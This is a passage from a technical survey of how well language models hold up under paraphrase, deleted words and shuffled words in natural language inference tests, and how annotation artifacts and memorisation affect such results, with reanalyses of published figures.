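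Few papers report flip rates by gold label for the stronger models of 2025 and 2026. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, come close to an entailment test with 350 questions that ask whether something follows from given statements, or whether a simple fact is true. The answers are "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined", and each question has four reformulations. Surface rewording, such as a change to the passive voice, had little effect. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini answered both the original and the reworded question correctly 94.0% to 99.7% of the time. Logical rewrites were harder. When a statement of the form "if P then Q" became "if not Q then not P", GPT-5.4-mini answered both versions correctly only 72.4% of the time.

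The results are not reported separately for each correct answer, but one failure was clearly one-sided. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". Without high reasoning effort, it gave that answer 5 times. With high effort, it gave the answer to 24 of the 50 original questions and 38 of their doubly negated versions, so at least 14 answers changed. If a researcher merged "No" and "Cannot be determined" into one label, as PaRTE merges contradiction and neutral, these changes would count as flips only where the correct answer was "Yes". The flip rates for the two labels would then differ widely because of the model's excessive caution, not because of a cue in the questions.

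As models improve, they also produce fewer flips to compare between labels. A model that changed its answer on 2% of PaRTE's examples would produce about 23 flips. If the examples were independent and evenly divided between the labels, those flips would have to split at least 17 to 6 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. PaRTE could show that such a model is stable under paraphrase, but it could hardly show whether the few flips favour one label.

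## Paraphrase consistency on examples with and without artifacts

A more direct way to look for artifacts than comparing flip rates by gold label is to pick out the examples that probably contain one and check whether models are less stable on them than on the rest. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger did this with human-written paraphrases in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024). Their model was inconsistent on both kinds of example, so artifacts cannot be the only cause. It is much harder to tell from their results how much artifacts contribute.

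### Updates that strengthen or weaken a hypothesis

Most of their examples come from defeasible inference, in which a person may withdraw a reasonable conclusion after learning more. Each problem has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise neither entails nor contradicts, and a third sentence called the update. The model must decide whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the premise describes a woman throwing a ball down a bowling alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The update that the ball falls in the gutter first makes the hypothesis less likely, so it is called a weakener.

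An entailment label indicates whether the premise determines if the hypothesis is true. Defeasible inference uses pairs where the premise does not determine this, and adds an update to each. The update is labeled a strengthener or a weakener depending only on whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely, so a strengthened hypothesis may still be unlikely.

The dataset, δ-NLI, has the same weakness as SNLI, because crowd workers wrote each update to fit a label they had been given. In 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa on the updates alone and got 65% accuracy on the part of the dataset that uses SNLI's captions, 15 points better than guessing. With the premise and hypothesis as well, RoBERTa scored 82%. The other two parts use ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events, and SOCIAL, a collection of social norms such as "It's okay to cancel a job interview". SOCIAL has no premises.

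### Consistency within a group of paraphrases

Paraphrastic consistency, or P_C, is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of one problem. To estimate it, researchers need a group of paraphrases for each problem. Let θ be the share of a group that the model gets right. Two phrasings drawn at random from the group are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². The sum of these is 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), and averaging over all groups gives

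P_C = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)]

Suppose a model gets every phrasing right in one group and 60% of them right in another.

| Group | θ | Both right | Both wrong | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The average P_C is 0.76. In a two-way task, 1 − P_C is the flip rate, the probability that a model's predictions differ between two randomly chosen phrasings, which is 24% here. The flip rate on PaRTE is a slightly different measure because it always compares a paraphrase with the original.

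The formula slightly overstates consistency because it allows the same phrasing to be drawn twice. If the second group has five phrasings and the model gets three right, two different phrasings agree 40% of the time, not 52%. With eight phrasings per group, about the average in this study, the formula understates disagreement by an eighth, so a published consistency of 84.0% would become 81.7%.

P_C also depends on accuracy. The model above is 80% accurate overall, so its P_C could be anywhere from 0.68, if it gets 80% of every group right, to 1, if it gets 80% of the groups entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. To account for this, Srikanth and colleagues split the variance in correctness, A(1 − A) for accuracy A, into variance within groups, E[θ(1 − θ)], which comes from wording, and variance between groups. In the example, the variance within groups is 0.12 out of 0.16, so wording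 accounts for 75% of the total.

### Why constant answers score 100%

All the phrasings in a group have the same gold label, so a model that always gives the same answer gets either all or none of them right. θ is therefore always 1 or 0, and P_C is 100%.

The study's other task, abductive inference, is to pick the hypothesis that better explains two observations. Two simple models, one based on bags of words and one on a BiLSTM, had a paraphrase consistency of exactly 100% on this task, but their accuracy was 52.4% and 51.6%, barely above chance. A model would get such scores if it always chose the same option or used only the observations, which stay the same throughout a group because the paraphrasers rewrote only the hypotheses.

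Learning a task can lower a model's consistency. Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa was highly consistent after fine-tuning on 5% or less of the training data, when it gave every example the same prediction. Its consistency fell as it trained on more examples and began to tell them apart. But more pretraining raised both accuracy and consistency.

A model that is always wrong also gets a perfect P_C, even if its wrong answers differ. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small 2025 model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 0.0% right on both the original questions and the paraphrases, so its P_C would be about 100%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found several models that were very consistent across paraphrases, often with low accuracy. P_C is informative only alongside accuracy, and Srikanth and colleagues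 recommend reporting the two together.

### ParaNLU and its artifact split

To measure P_C, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, which has 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 problems. They took 250 problems from abductive inference and 250 from each part of δ-NLI. Three crowd workers saw each whole problem, and each wrote three paraphrases of the update (for δ-NLI) or of the two hypotheses (for abductive inference). One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase.

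The check let a paraphrase add a small detail if it kept the label and fitted the situation, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". A version in which two men re-wax their skateboards failed as a paraphrase of an update in which they adjust the wheels. Allowing added details makes the paraphrases more varied than machine-written ones. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine paraphrases than on human ones in every part except SOCIAL, so tests with model-written paraphrases, such as PaRTE, may make models look more consistent than they would be on human paraphrases. But some of the added details may also have made a problem easier or harder.

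For the artifact test, they trained a RoBERTa model on updates alone and used it to split the δ-NLI problems into two subsets. If it labeled a problem's original update correctly, they counted the problem as likely to contain an artifact, and otherwise as unlikely to. They then measured, on each subset, the consistency of a second RoBERTa model that read every sentence of a problem.

Their published figures include a correction for how they sampled the problems. They chose problems evenly across the range of the second model's confidence in the gold label, so the sample has far more difficult cases than the ordinary test set. On the SNLI part, this model got 51.2% of the sampled originals right, against 86.7% on the test set. The correction weights each confidence level by its share of the test set. In the table, the problem counts are inferred from the published accuracies, and the last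 column is calculated from the corrected figures. All columns except the counts are percentages.

| Part | Artifact | Problems (about) | Consistency, uncorrected | Consistency, corrected | Accuracy, corrected | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | likely | 162 | 74.7 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 35 |
| SNLI | unlikely | 88 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 79.6 | 49 |
| ATOMIC | likely | 143 | 76.4 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 37 |
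| ATOMIC | unlikely | 107 | 75.9 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 41 |
| SOCIAL | likely | 138 | 73.9 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 37 |
| SOCIAL | unlikely | 112 | 74.7 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 39 |

If reliance on artifacts were the only source of inconsistency, the model should be nearly perfectly consistent on problems where artifacts are unlikely. It was not, and Srikanth and colleagues concluded that other factors contribute. On the SNLI part, the model was 7.4 points less consistent on these problems than on those where artifacts are likely. A difference in this direction is expected if cues in the updates survive paraphrasing and keep the model's answers the same. On SOCIAL, the model was more consistent where artifacts are unlikely, but it was also more accurate there, and wording accounts for nearly the same share of the variance in both subsets.

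The 7.4-point gap is fragile. It comes from the weighting, since the two subsets differ by less than one point in all three parts before the correction. Each tenth of the confidence range contains about 25 of the 250 SNLI problems. A model that is 87% accurate is probably very confident on most of the test set, so the top tenth gets most of the weight. If that tenth has the same mix of problems as the sample, it holds about 16 likely and 9 unlikely ones. Chance could easily produce a 7-point gap between groups that small, and the published figures have no error margins.

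### Lucky guesses in the split

With only two labels, random guessing is right half the time, so many problems in the "likely" subset are there by luck. Suppose the update-only model detects a cue in a share s of the updates and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2. It was right on about 65% of the 250 SNLI problems, which gives s ≈ 0.30, or roughly 74 problems. The other 88 problems in the likely subset would be lucky guesses. On SOCIAL, its accuracy was about 55%, so only about 26 of the 138 "likely" problems would contain a cue it had detected.

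This dilutes any real difference between the subsets. If artifacts changed the model's consistency by 10 points, the SOCIAL comparison would show about 2.

Like SNLI's hard items, the "unlikely" subset can contain cues that point to the wrong label. An update-only model also cannot detect cues in the other sentences or in how many words the update shares with them. Some of the inconsistency that Srikanth and colleagues attribute to factors other than artifacts could come from these cues.

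### Did the cues survive paraphrasing?

The update-only model's accuracy on the likely subset dropped from 100% on the originals to a corrected 54.6% on the SNLI paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues took this as a sign that most artifacts a partial-input model can detect do not survive paraphrasing.

Accuracy starts at 100% on the likely subset and 0% on the unlikely subset because the first includes only problems whose originals the model labeled correctly, and the second only those it labeled incorrectly. On any later measurement, both figures will tend to move towards the model's average, an effect known as regression to the mean. Even if the data contained no artifacts, a model that tossed a coin for every phrasing would go from 100% to 50% on the likely subset and from 0% to 50% on the unlikely subset.

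Checking whether the cues survived requires recombining the two subsets. The table does this with the update-only model's uncorrected accuracies, in percent, and the problem counts above.

| Part | Originals, all | Paraphrases, likely | Paraphrases, unlikely | Paraphrases, all (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 65 | 81.8 | 20.7 | 60 |
| ATOMIC | 57 | 77.6 | 21.3 | 54 |
| SOCIAL | 55 | 77.2 | 28.8 | 56 |

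On the SNLI part, the model beat chance by 15 points on the originals and by about 10 on the paraphrases, so it kept roughly two thirds of its advantage. It kept all of its advantage on SOCIAL and about half on ATOMIC, where its advantage was small to begin with. Many of the cues therefore seem to have survived paraphrasing, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

The corrected figures look worse, but they may not be accuracies on each subset. For SNLI they are 54.6% and 6.9%, about two thirds of the uncorrected 81.8% and one third of the uncorrected 20.7%. The update-only model is right on about two thirds of the ordinary test set, so the correction may have multiplied each figure by its subset's share of the test set. If so, adding the two gives a corrected accuracy of 61.5% on all paraphrases, not far below the 65% on ordinary test items. This explanation is based only on the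 arithmetic, but the ATOMIC and SOCIAL figures also roughly fit it.

### Consistency in newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now outdated, and work on newer ones tends to measure consistency without sorting the examples by artifact. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) applied the same formula to the SNLI part of δ-NLI, but instead of paraphrases they grouped problems that depend on the same fact, such as whether some people are friends. A group can contain both strengtheners and weakeners, so a constant answer no longer guarantees a perfect score. Consistency was 83.6% for humans and ranged from 74.5% for Llama-3-8B to 88.7% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was 92.6% accurate. The lowest possible consistency at that accuracy is about 86%, so GPT-4o's errors were spread over many facts rather than concentrated in a few that it lacked. Srikanth and Rudinger warn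 that artifacts in the updates may have raised the scores of the fine-tuned models.

Regression to the mean also complicates a result from Thakur, An and colleagues (2026). In *The Wording Effect*, they reworded mathematical and factual questions about 20 times each and tested eight models of up to 34 billion parameters. Strong models lost more right answers than they gained, while the weakest often gained more than they lost. Losses minus gains rose almost linearly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). The paper concludes that the best models' scores depend most on wording.

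However, the more accurate a model is on the original questions, the more right answers it can lose when they are reworded, and the fewer wrong answers it can correct. Phi-4's right answers were more stable than Mistral-7B's, for example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 was right on 93.4% of the originals and on 38.2% in every wording, so 59% of its right answers became wrong in at least one rewording. On the harder MATH-Hard set, Mistral-7B was right on 9.0% of the originals and on none in every wording, so all of its right answers became wrong at least once.

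The number of rewordings also affects measured robustness. A model that fails each of 20 independent rewordings 4.4% of the time would fail at least one of them for 59% of the examples it originally got right. P_C compares two phrasings at a time, so adding rewordings does not by itself lower it. At the same failure rate, P_C would be about 92%.

Very small tests give only a rough estimate of how consistent the strongest models are. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same yes-or-no moral verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 paraphrase pairs, with a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

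A model can also be highly consistent and still biased towards one label. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine language models on generated conversations in which new evidence supports or undermines an earlier conclusion. Nearly all the models tended to accept the supporting evidence and resist the undermining evidence, and several correctly recognised that an update weakened a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. A model that resists every phrasing of a weakening update gets the whole group of paraphrases wrong but is still perfectly consistent as measured by P_C.

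## Accuracy that survives deleted and shuffled words

Deleting every noun or shuffling the words, unlike paraphrasing, usually destroys the meaning of a pair, so a model that still answers correctly must be getting the label from what is left. It may be using label-dependent artifacts, because cues such as "not" stay in the text after the nouns are deleted.

### Earlier experiments on damaged text

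Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then deleted all words of one class from the development pairs. BERT's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 74.0% without verbs and 69.8% without nouns, both more than twice the accuracy of random guessing. BERT correctly labeled a contradiction whose premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and hypothesis "Every single is a". A person could work out that label too, since "not all" conflicts with "every single". But BERT also correctly labeled an entailed pair reduced to "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving". A person could not work out the label from those words, although a random guess would be right a third of the time.

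RoBERTa-large lost more on the first round of ANLI, where its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% without nouns. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI contains fewer artifacts than MNLI. On the third round, RoBERTa lost only 12 points, less than BERT's 14 on MNLI, but its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.4%, just below chance. A loss in points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far above chance the model started.

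The same team deleted word classes, such as nouns, from the data for eight language tasks in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022). Without nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.9% on MNLI and from 70.0% to 53.8% on RTE, where always giving the more common answer would score about one point lower. On a paraphrase dataset, RoBERTa predicted a missing noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. Some of the surviving accuracy may therefore come from reconstructing the missing words.

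Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, sorted the words of each MNLI hypothesis alphabetically. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 79% of the pairs, with an average confidence of about 95%, although crowd workers judged 94% of a sample of sorted sentences to be meaningless.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, reordered the words of both sentences in each MNLI pair in 100 different ways. When RoBERTa had labeled the original pair correctly, it also gave the gold label to 70.7% of the reorderings. For 98.7% of all pairs, it gave the gold label to at least one reordering, but this is weaker evidence because random guessing would also succeed at least once in 100 attempts on almost every pair. Two experts who labeled 200 reordered pairs got 58% and 38% right. This comparison exaggerates RoBERTa's lead over the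 experts, because Sinha and colleagues had chosen only reorderings that RoBERTa labeled correctly.

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) took RTE pairs that three fine-tuned models had labeled correctly and shuffled the words in the hypotheses. The models still labeled 75.7% of the pairs correctly, about halfway between chance and their original 100%.

Models may become insensitive to word order before they are trained on any entailment data. According to *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), masked language models owe much of their success to statistics about which words occur together, which they can learn even from shuffled sentences.

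### Centred accuracy and retention

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiments in November 2026 on eight large language models. Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 have downloadable weights, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 ran on a hosted service. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also fine-tuned several smaller models, and their MNLI results for BERT and RoBERTa were within 0.6 points of the earlier ones.

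They used 19 edits of four kinds.

- Delete all words of one class, such as nouns.
- Keep only certain classes, such as nouns and verbs.
- Cut each sentence into runs of one, two or three words and shuffle the runs.
- Remove the premise, or swap it with the hypothesis.

The models were not trained on the tasks. A prompt asked for a one-word answer, and seven of the eight gave it without reasoning first. The eighth, Grok 4.7, always reasons before it answers.

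Damaged text often made a model favour one answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI pairs, up from 63% on intact text. Its scores for the possible answers could still differ from pair to pair in an informative way, and plain accuracy would miss that. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated centred accuracy, which involves three steps:

1. For each kind of edit, average the model's score for each answer over all the test items.
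2. Subtract that average from the answer's score on every item.
3. Count the answer with the highest remaining score as the prediction.

The table applies this to four invented pairs in the two-way task. The scores are log-probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| Gold label | Score for "entailed" | Score for "not-entailed" | Plain prediction | Centred score for "entailed" | Centred score for "not-entailed" | Centred prediction |
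|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailed | −0.9 | −0.5 | not-entailed | 0.7 | −0.2 | entailed |
| entailed | −1.1 | −0.4 | not-entailed | 0.5 | −0.1 | entailed |
| not-entailed | −2.0 | −0.2 | not-entailed | −0.4 | 0.1 | not-entailed |
| not-entailed | −2.4 | −0.1 | not-entailed | −0.8 | 0.2 | not-entailed |

The averages are −1.6 for "entailed" and −0.3 for "not-entailed". Plain accuracy is 50% and centred accuracy is 100%, because the model always scored "not-entailed" higher, but by a smaller margin on the entailed pairs. Centring does not use the gold labels.

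Centred accuracy measures how much information about the label remains in the scores, not how the model behaves. A user who gave the invented model a damaged pair would always receive the answer "not-entailed". That may be the right response, since nobody can infer "The of saving" from anything. *JustLogic* faced a similar problem when it replaced the premises of its deduction problems with premises from other problems. A model that reasons correctly should then answer "Uncertain", but scoring it against the original labels would penalise that answer.

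The second measure is retention, the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact text, s_pert is the score after the edit, and c is the score expected by chance. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means a fall to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI pairs and had a retention of 63% with nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so its centred accuracy after the edit was about 33.3 + 0.63 × (88.9 − 33.3) = 68.3%. Its accuracy without centring was 63.0%.

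Retention makes the 2021 results easier to compare. BERT retained 72% on MNLI without nouns, while RoBERTa-large retained 26%, 17% and −8% on the three rounds of ANLI.

### How much models retain without nouns

The table shows the percentage of accuracy that models retain when nouns are removed. The RoBERTa row combines results from two models, because the one tested on ANLI was larger and had more training data.

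| System | MNLI | RTE | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 40 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 40 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 29 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 34 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly retained more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 had nearly the same retention on MNLI. Mistral's MNLI figure is probably too low because its scores were unavailable, so the result could not be centred. Centring raised DeepSeek's MNLI retention from 22% to 49%.

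Only Grok had similar retention on the two datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, which is less than twice as much. Grok answered only 400 items per task or ANLI round, so its MNLI retention is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. Its 38% on ANLI therefore sets it apart, because that figure is higher than any other system's and uncertain by only about 6 points. Since the comparison includes only one reasoning model and no centring, it is too early to say that reasoning was the cause.

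RTE, the source of PaRTE's examples, looks more like ANLI than MNLI. This is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of hypothesis-only classifiers on RTE. But RTE has only 277 development pairs, so each RTE figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

ANLI's low retention may have causes besides fewer artifacts. When the researchers deleted numerals, the four open models retained 96–98% on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. ANLI answers evidently depend more often on a date or an amount. Many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages full of names, so deleting nouns may also remove more of the evidence a careful reader would need.

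Shuffling single words gave a similar contrast. The six models with centred results retained 32–52% on MNLI and 2–26% on ANLI. But current models can recover a good deal from shuffled text even when there is no label for the words to reveal. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given worked solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the words in random order, still found the right answer 62% to 90% of the time, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals.

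### Did the models remember the test items?

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model may have seen its test items during training and may recognise them even when words are missing. If memorisation explains why models keep so much of their accuracy, they should keep more of it on items that appeared in their training text and on the datasets that leaked the most. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of leakage in three ways.

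1. They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. It was right 43–70% of the time on tasks with sentence pairs, but mostly because it copied the word from the other sentence. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and MNLI (29.0%) was no easier than the first round of ANLI (34.0%).
2. They used a method called Min-K%++, which looks at how much probability a model gives to the least likely words in a text, since text that a model has seen should surprise it less. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar. Qwen did not show this pattern.
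3. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the items. The search found 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Of the 448 MNLI hypotheses long enough to check, it found 18.

The second and third results are evidence against memorisation, because the text of ANLI looks more familiar than that of MNLI, yet the models retained less accuracy on it. The familiarity probably comes from Wikipedia, the source of those ANLI premises, and reading a Wikipedia article does not teach a model the label of a hypothesis written later.

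They also compared the items whose premises the search had found to the remaining items in the same dataset. They made 80 comparisons across four open models, four test sets and five edits. The difference was statistically reliable in 7 of them, and chance alone would produce about 4. The differences went in both directions and averaged −0.8 points.

All three methods can miss leakage. Likelihood signals like the one in Min-K%++ can be weak for modern models, according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). The search covered only exact matches in the data of an older OLMo version, so it would have missed a copy of MNLI stored in another format, for example in a code repository. The hosted models can't be searched this way because their training data are secret.

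### Did the models use cues in the hypothesis?

If cues explain the high retention, models should keep more of their accuracy after an edit on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right (easy items) than on those it gets wrong (hard items). This difference should disappear when the edit deletes the cues.

Qwen and the two OLMo models fit the prediction on MNLI. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when there was no premise. Without nouns, Qwen's accuracy fell only 2.0 points less on easy items, though the difference was still statistically reliable.

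The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never". The three models then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that the cues lie in the deleted words.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. On intact text, OLMo 3 32B got 93.6% of the easy items and 87.4% of the hard ones right. An edit that brought both groups down to the same accuracy would therefore lower accuracy on the easy items by 6.2 points more, even if no cue were involved. The extra loss was at most 4.4 points, so the model was still slightly more accurate on the easy items after the edit.

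Adverbs provide better support for the cue explanation. The part-of-speech tagger treats "not" and "never" as adverbs. When the researchers deleted all adverbs, the four open models retained 73–77% on MNLI and 82–84% on ANLI. Adverbs therefore mattered more on MNLI, whereas nouns, verbs and numerals mattered more on ANLI. In the 2021 experiment, too, BERT lost 11 points on MNLI when adverbs were deleted and 14 when nouns were deleted, although MNLI's development pairs contain more than four times as many nouns as adverbs.

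The other models did not show a consistent advantage on easy MNLI items.

- Muse Glimmer had one only when the verbs were missing or single words were shuffled.
- GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when the nouns were missing, and showed no reliable difference under the other edits.
- DeepSeek had an advantage of 7.9 points, but only without the premise.
- Mistral and Grok had none.

The hosted models answered at most 2,000 MNLI pairs, so small differences could have gone unnoticed, but GPT-4o's result went in the opposite direction from the one expected. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that these models may have memorised MNLI.

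### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the models on 368 new items based on recent Wikipedia text. These are the 168 pairs that language models wrote in MNLI's style, the 148 "cue-free" pairs, and 52 that pair a sentence from a new article with its later revision. If memorisation explained the high retention on MNLI, retention should drop sharply on all the new items. If cues explained it, retention should stay high on the MNLI-style items and shrink on the cue-free ones.

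The table gives retention in percent on the two main sets.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
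| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were deleted, all eight models retained more accuracy on MNLI-style items than on cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. Within the MNLI-style set, deleting nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The hosted models also showed this advantage, though they had not on MNLI itself.

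Memorisation cannot explain these results. Single comparisons are less certain, because each retention figure has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points, and the true rates behind DeepSeek's 53% and 49% could easily be equal. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because the models all answered the same items.

The labels are another weak point. Most items had only one annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. Agreement was high on the 32 items with several annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers' filter favoured obvious pairs, which may partly explain why the models were 93–100% accurate on intact text.

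A deeper problem is that the two styles put the evidence for the label in different words. The table shows a contradiction in each style for an invented premise, "The museum opened in May".

| Text | Original | Without nouns | Only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | The museum opened in May | The opened in | museum opened May |
| MNLI-style contradiction | The museum did not open in May | The did not open in | museum did open May |
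| Cue-free contradiction | The museum opened in August | The opened in | museum opened August |

A model that compared the two sentences without shortcuts would still recognise the MNLI-style contradiction with the nouns deleted, because one sentence contains "opened" and the other "did not open". It would miss the cue-free contradiction, because the two damaged sentences are identical. With only nouns and verbs left, it would miss the MNLI-style contradiction and recognise the cue-free one. Legitimate comparison would therefore produce the same crossover as always answering "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not".

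On MNLI, the six models with centred results retained 17–39% when given only the hypothesis, but 47–70% when given both sentences without nouns. Some of the surviving accuracy could come from hypothesis cues, but the premise, even without its nouns, clearly added to it, through word overlap, comparison of the two sentences, or both.

Every model also got at least 93% of the cue-free items right on intact text, so the models do not need the cues. A high score on MNLI could therefore come from good inference, the cues, or any mixture of the two.

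### When a model already knows the answer

A model can also stay accurate when its text is damaged because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from the biomedical dataset BioASQ. They edited only the evidence passages and left the questions, which serve as the hypotheses, intact. As the passages became more damaged, most models answered "yes" more often, so the researchers scored them by AUC. This measures how well a model's scores separate the two answers, regardless of which answer it prefers. The table gives the range, across five models, of the percentage of above-chance AUC retained.

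| What the model could read | MNLI | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis or question only | 26–51 | 64–89 |
| Text without nouns | 55–79 | 88–98 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 38–47 | 83–96 |

BioASQ's questions contain at most weak cues, so the models most likely retained so much accuracy because they had learned the biomedical facts from other texts. They could also have memorised the questions, but there is little sign of that. On BioASQ's factual questions, which ask for a name or term, models given no evidence did about as well on questions written after their training as on older ones. There were too few recent yes-or-no questions to run the same check.

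The passages still mattered. With the score without any passage as the baseline instead of chance, the open models and DeepSeek kept 51–73% of the gain from the passages when only nouns and verbs were left. On MNLI, the corresponding figure for the gain from the premise was between −8% and 25%.

Answering without the evidence is sometimes legitimate. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), researchers gave 12 reasoning models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. Some correct answers came from shallow shortcuts, such as picking the one item that did not belong in a kitchen, but others came from recalling facts or eliminating implausible choices. On an entailment test, however, using outside knowledge in place of the premise is a mistake. It led the models McKenna and colleagues tested to accept familiar hypotheses that the premise did not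 support.

Prior knowledge can also lower the flip rate on a paraphrase test. A model that answers a BioASQ question from memory will usually give the same answer after a researcher rewords the passage, whether or not it has understood either version.

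## Building and reporting robustness tests with fewer artifacts

A model may keep its answer after an edit because it understands both texts, because a cue survived the edit, or because it learned the answer during training. Researchers can make it less likely that cues explain the result by changing the data or by training models to discount cues. Every remedy so far leaves some cues in place, and several add new ones, so researchers still need to check the finished test.

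### Balancing and filtering the data

Balancing gives each cue the same mix of labels as the rest of the dataset. The earlier counts of "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in MNLI show the drawback of doing this.

| Treatment | Contradictions with a negation word | Entailed | Neutral | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 76% |
| Remove the contradictions | 0 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 0% |
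| Balance the labels | 1,521 | 1,521 | 1,521 | 33% |

Removing the contradictions only reverses the cue, as in the earlier example of "no", so Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing. But balancing discards 69% of the hypotheses with a negation word. Hypotheses without one also need balancing, because slightly too few of them are contradictions. In total, balancing for this single cue discards 14% of the training data.

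*UNMASK* retrained only the last layer of BERT on equal-sized groups for every combination of label and cue. BERT's accuracy fell by 3.4 points on MNLI and did not improve on HANS. On a dataset of toxic comments, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that retraining the last layer alone cannot correct sentence patterns that are spread over three labels.

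In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object to balancing in principle. Balancing single words still leaves combinations of words that predict the label, but balancing every combination leaves a model nothing to learn. They add that full balancing would remove useful knowledge, such as common-sense assumptions that hold unless the text contradicts them.

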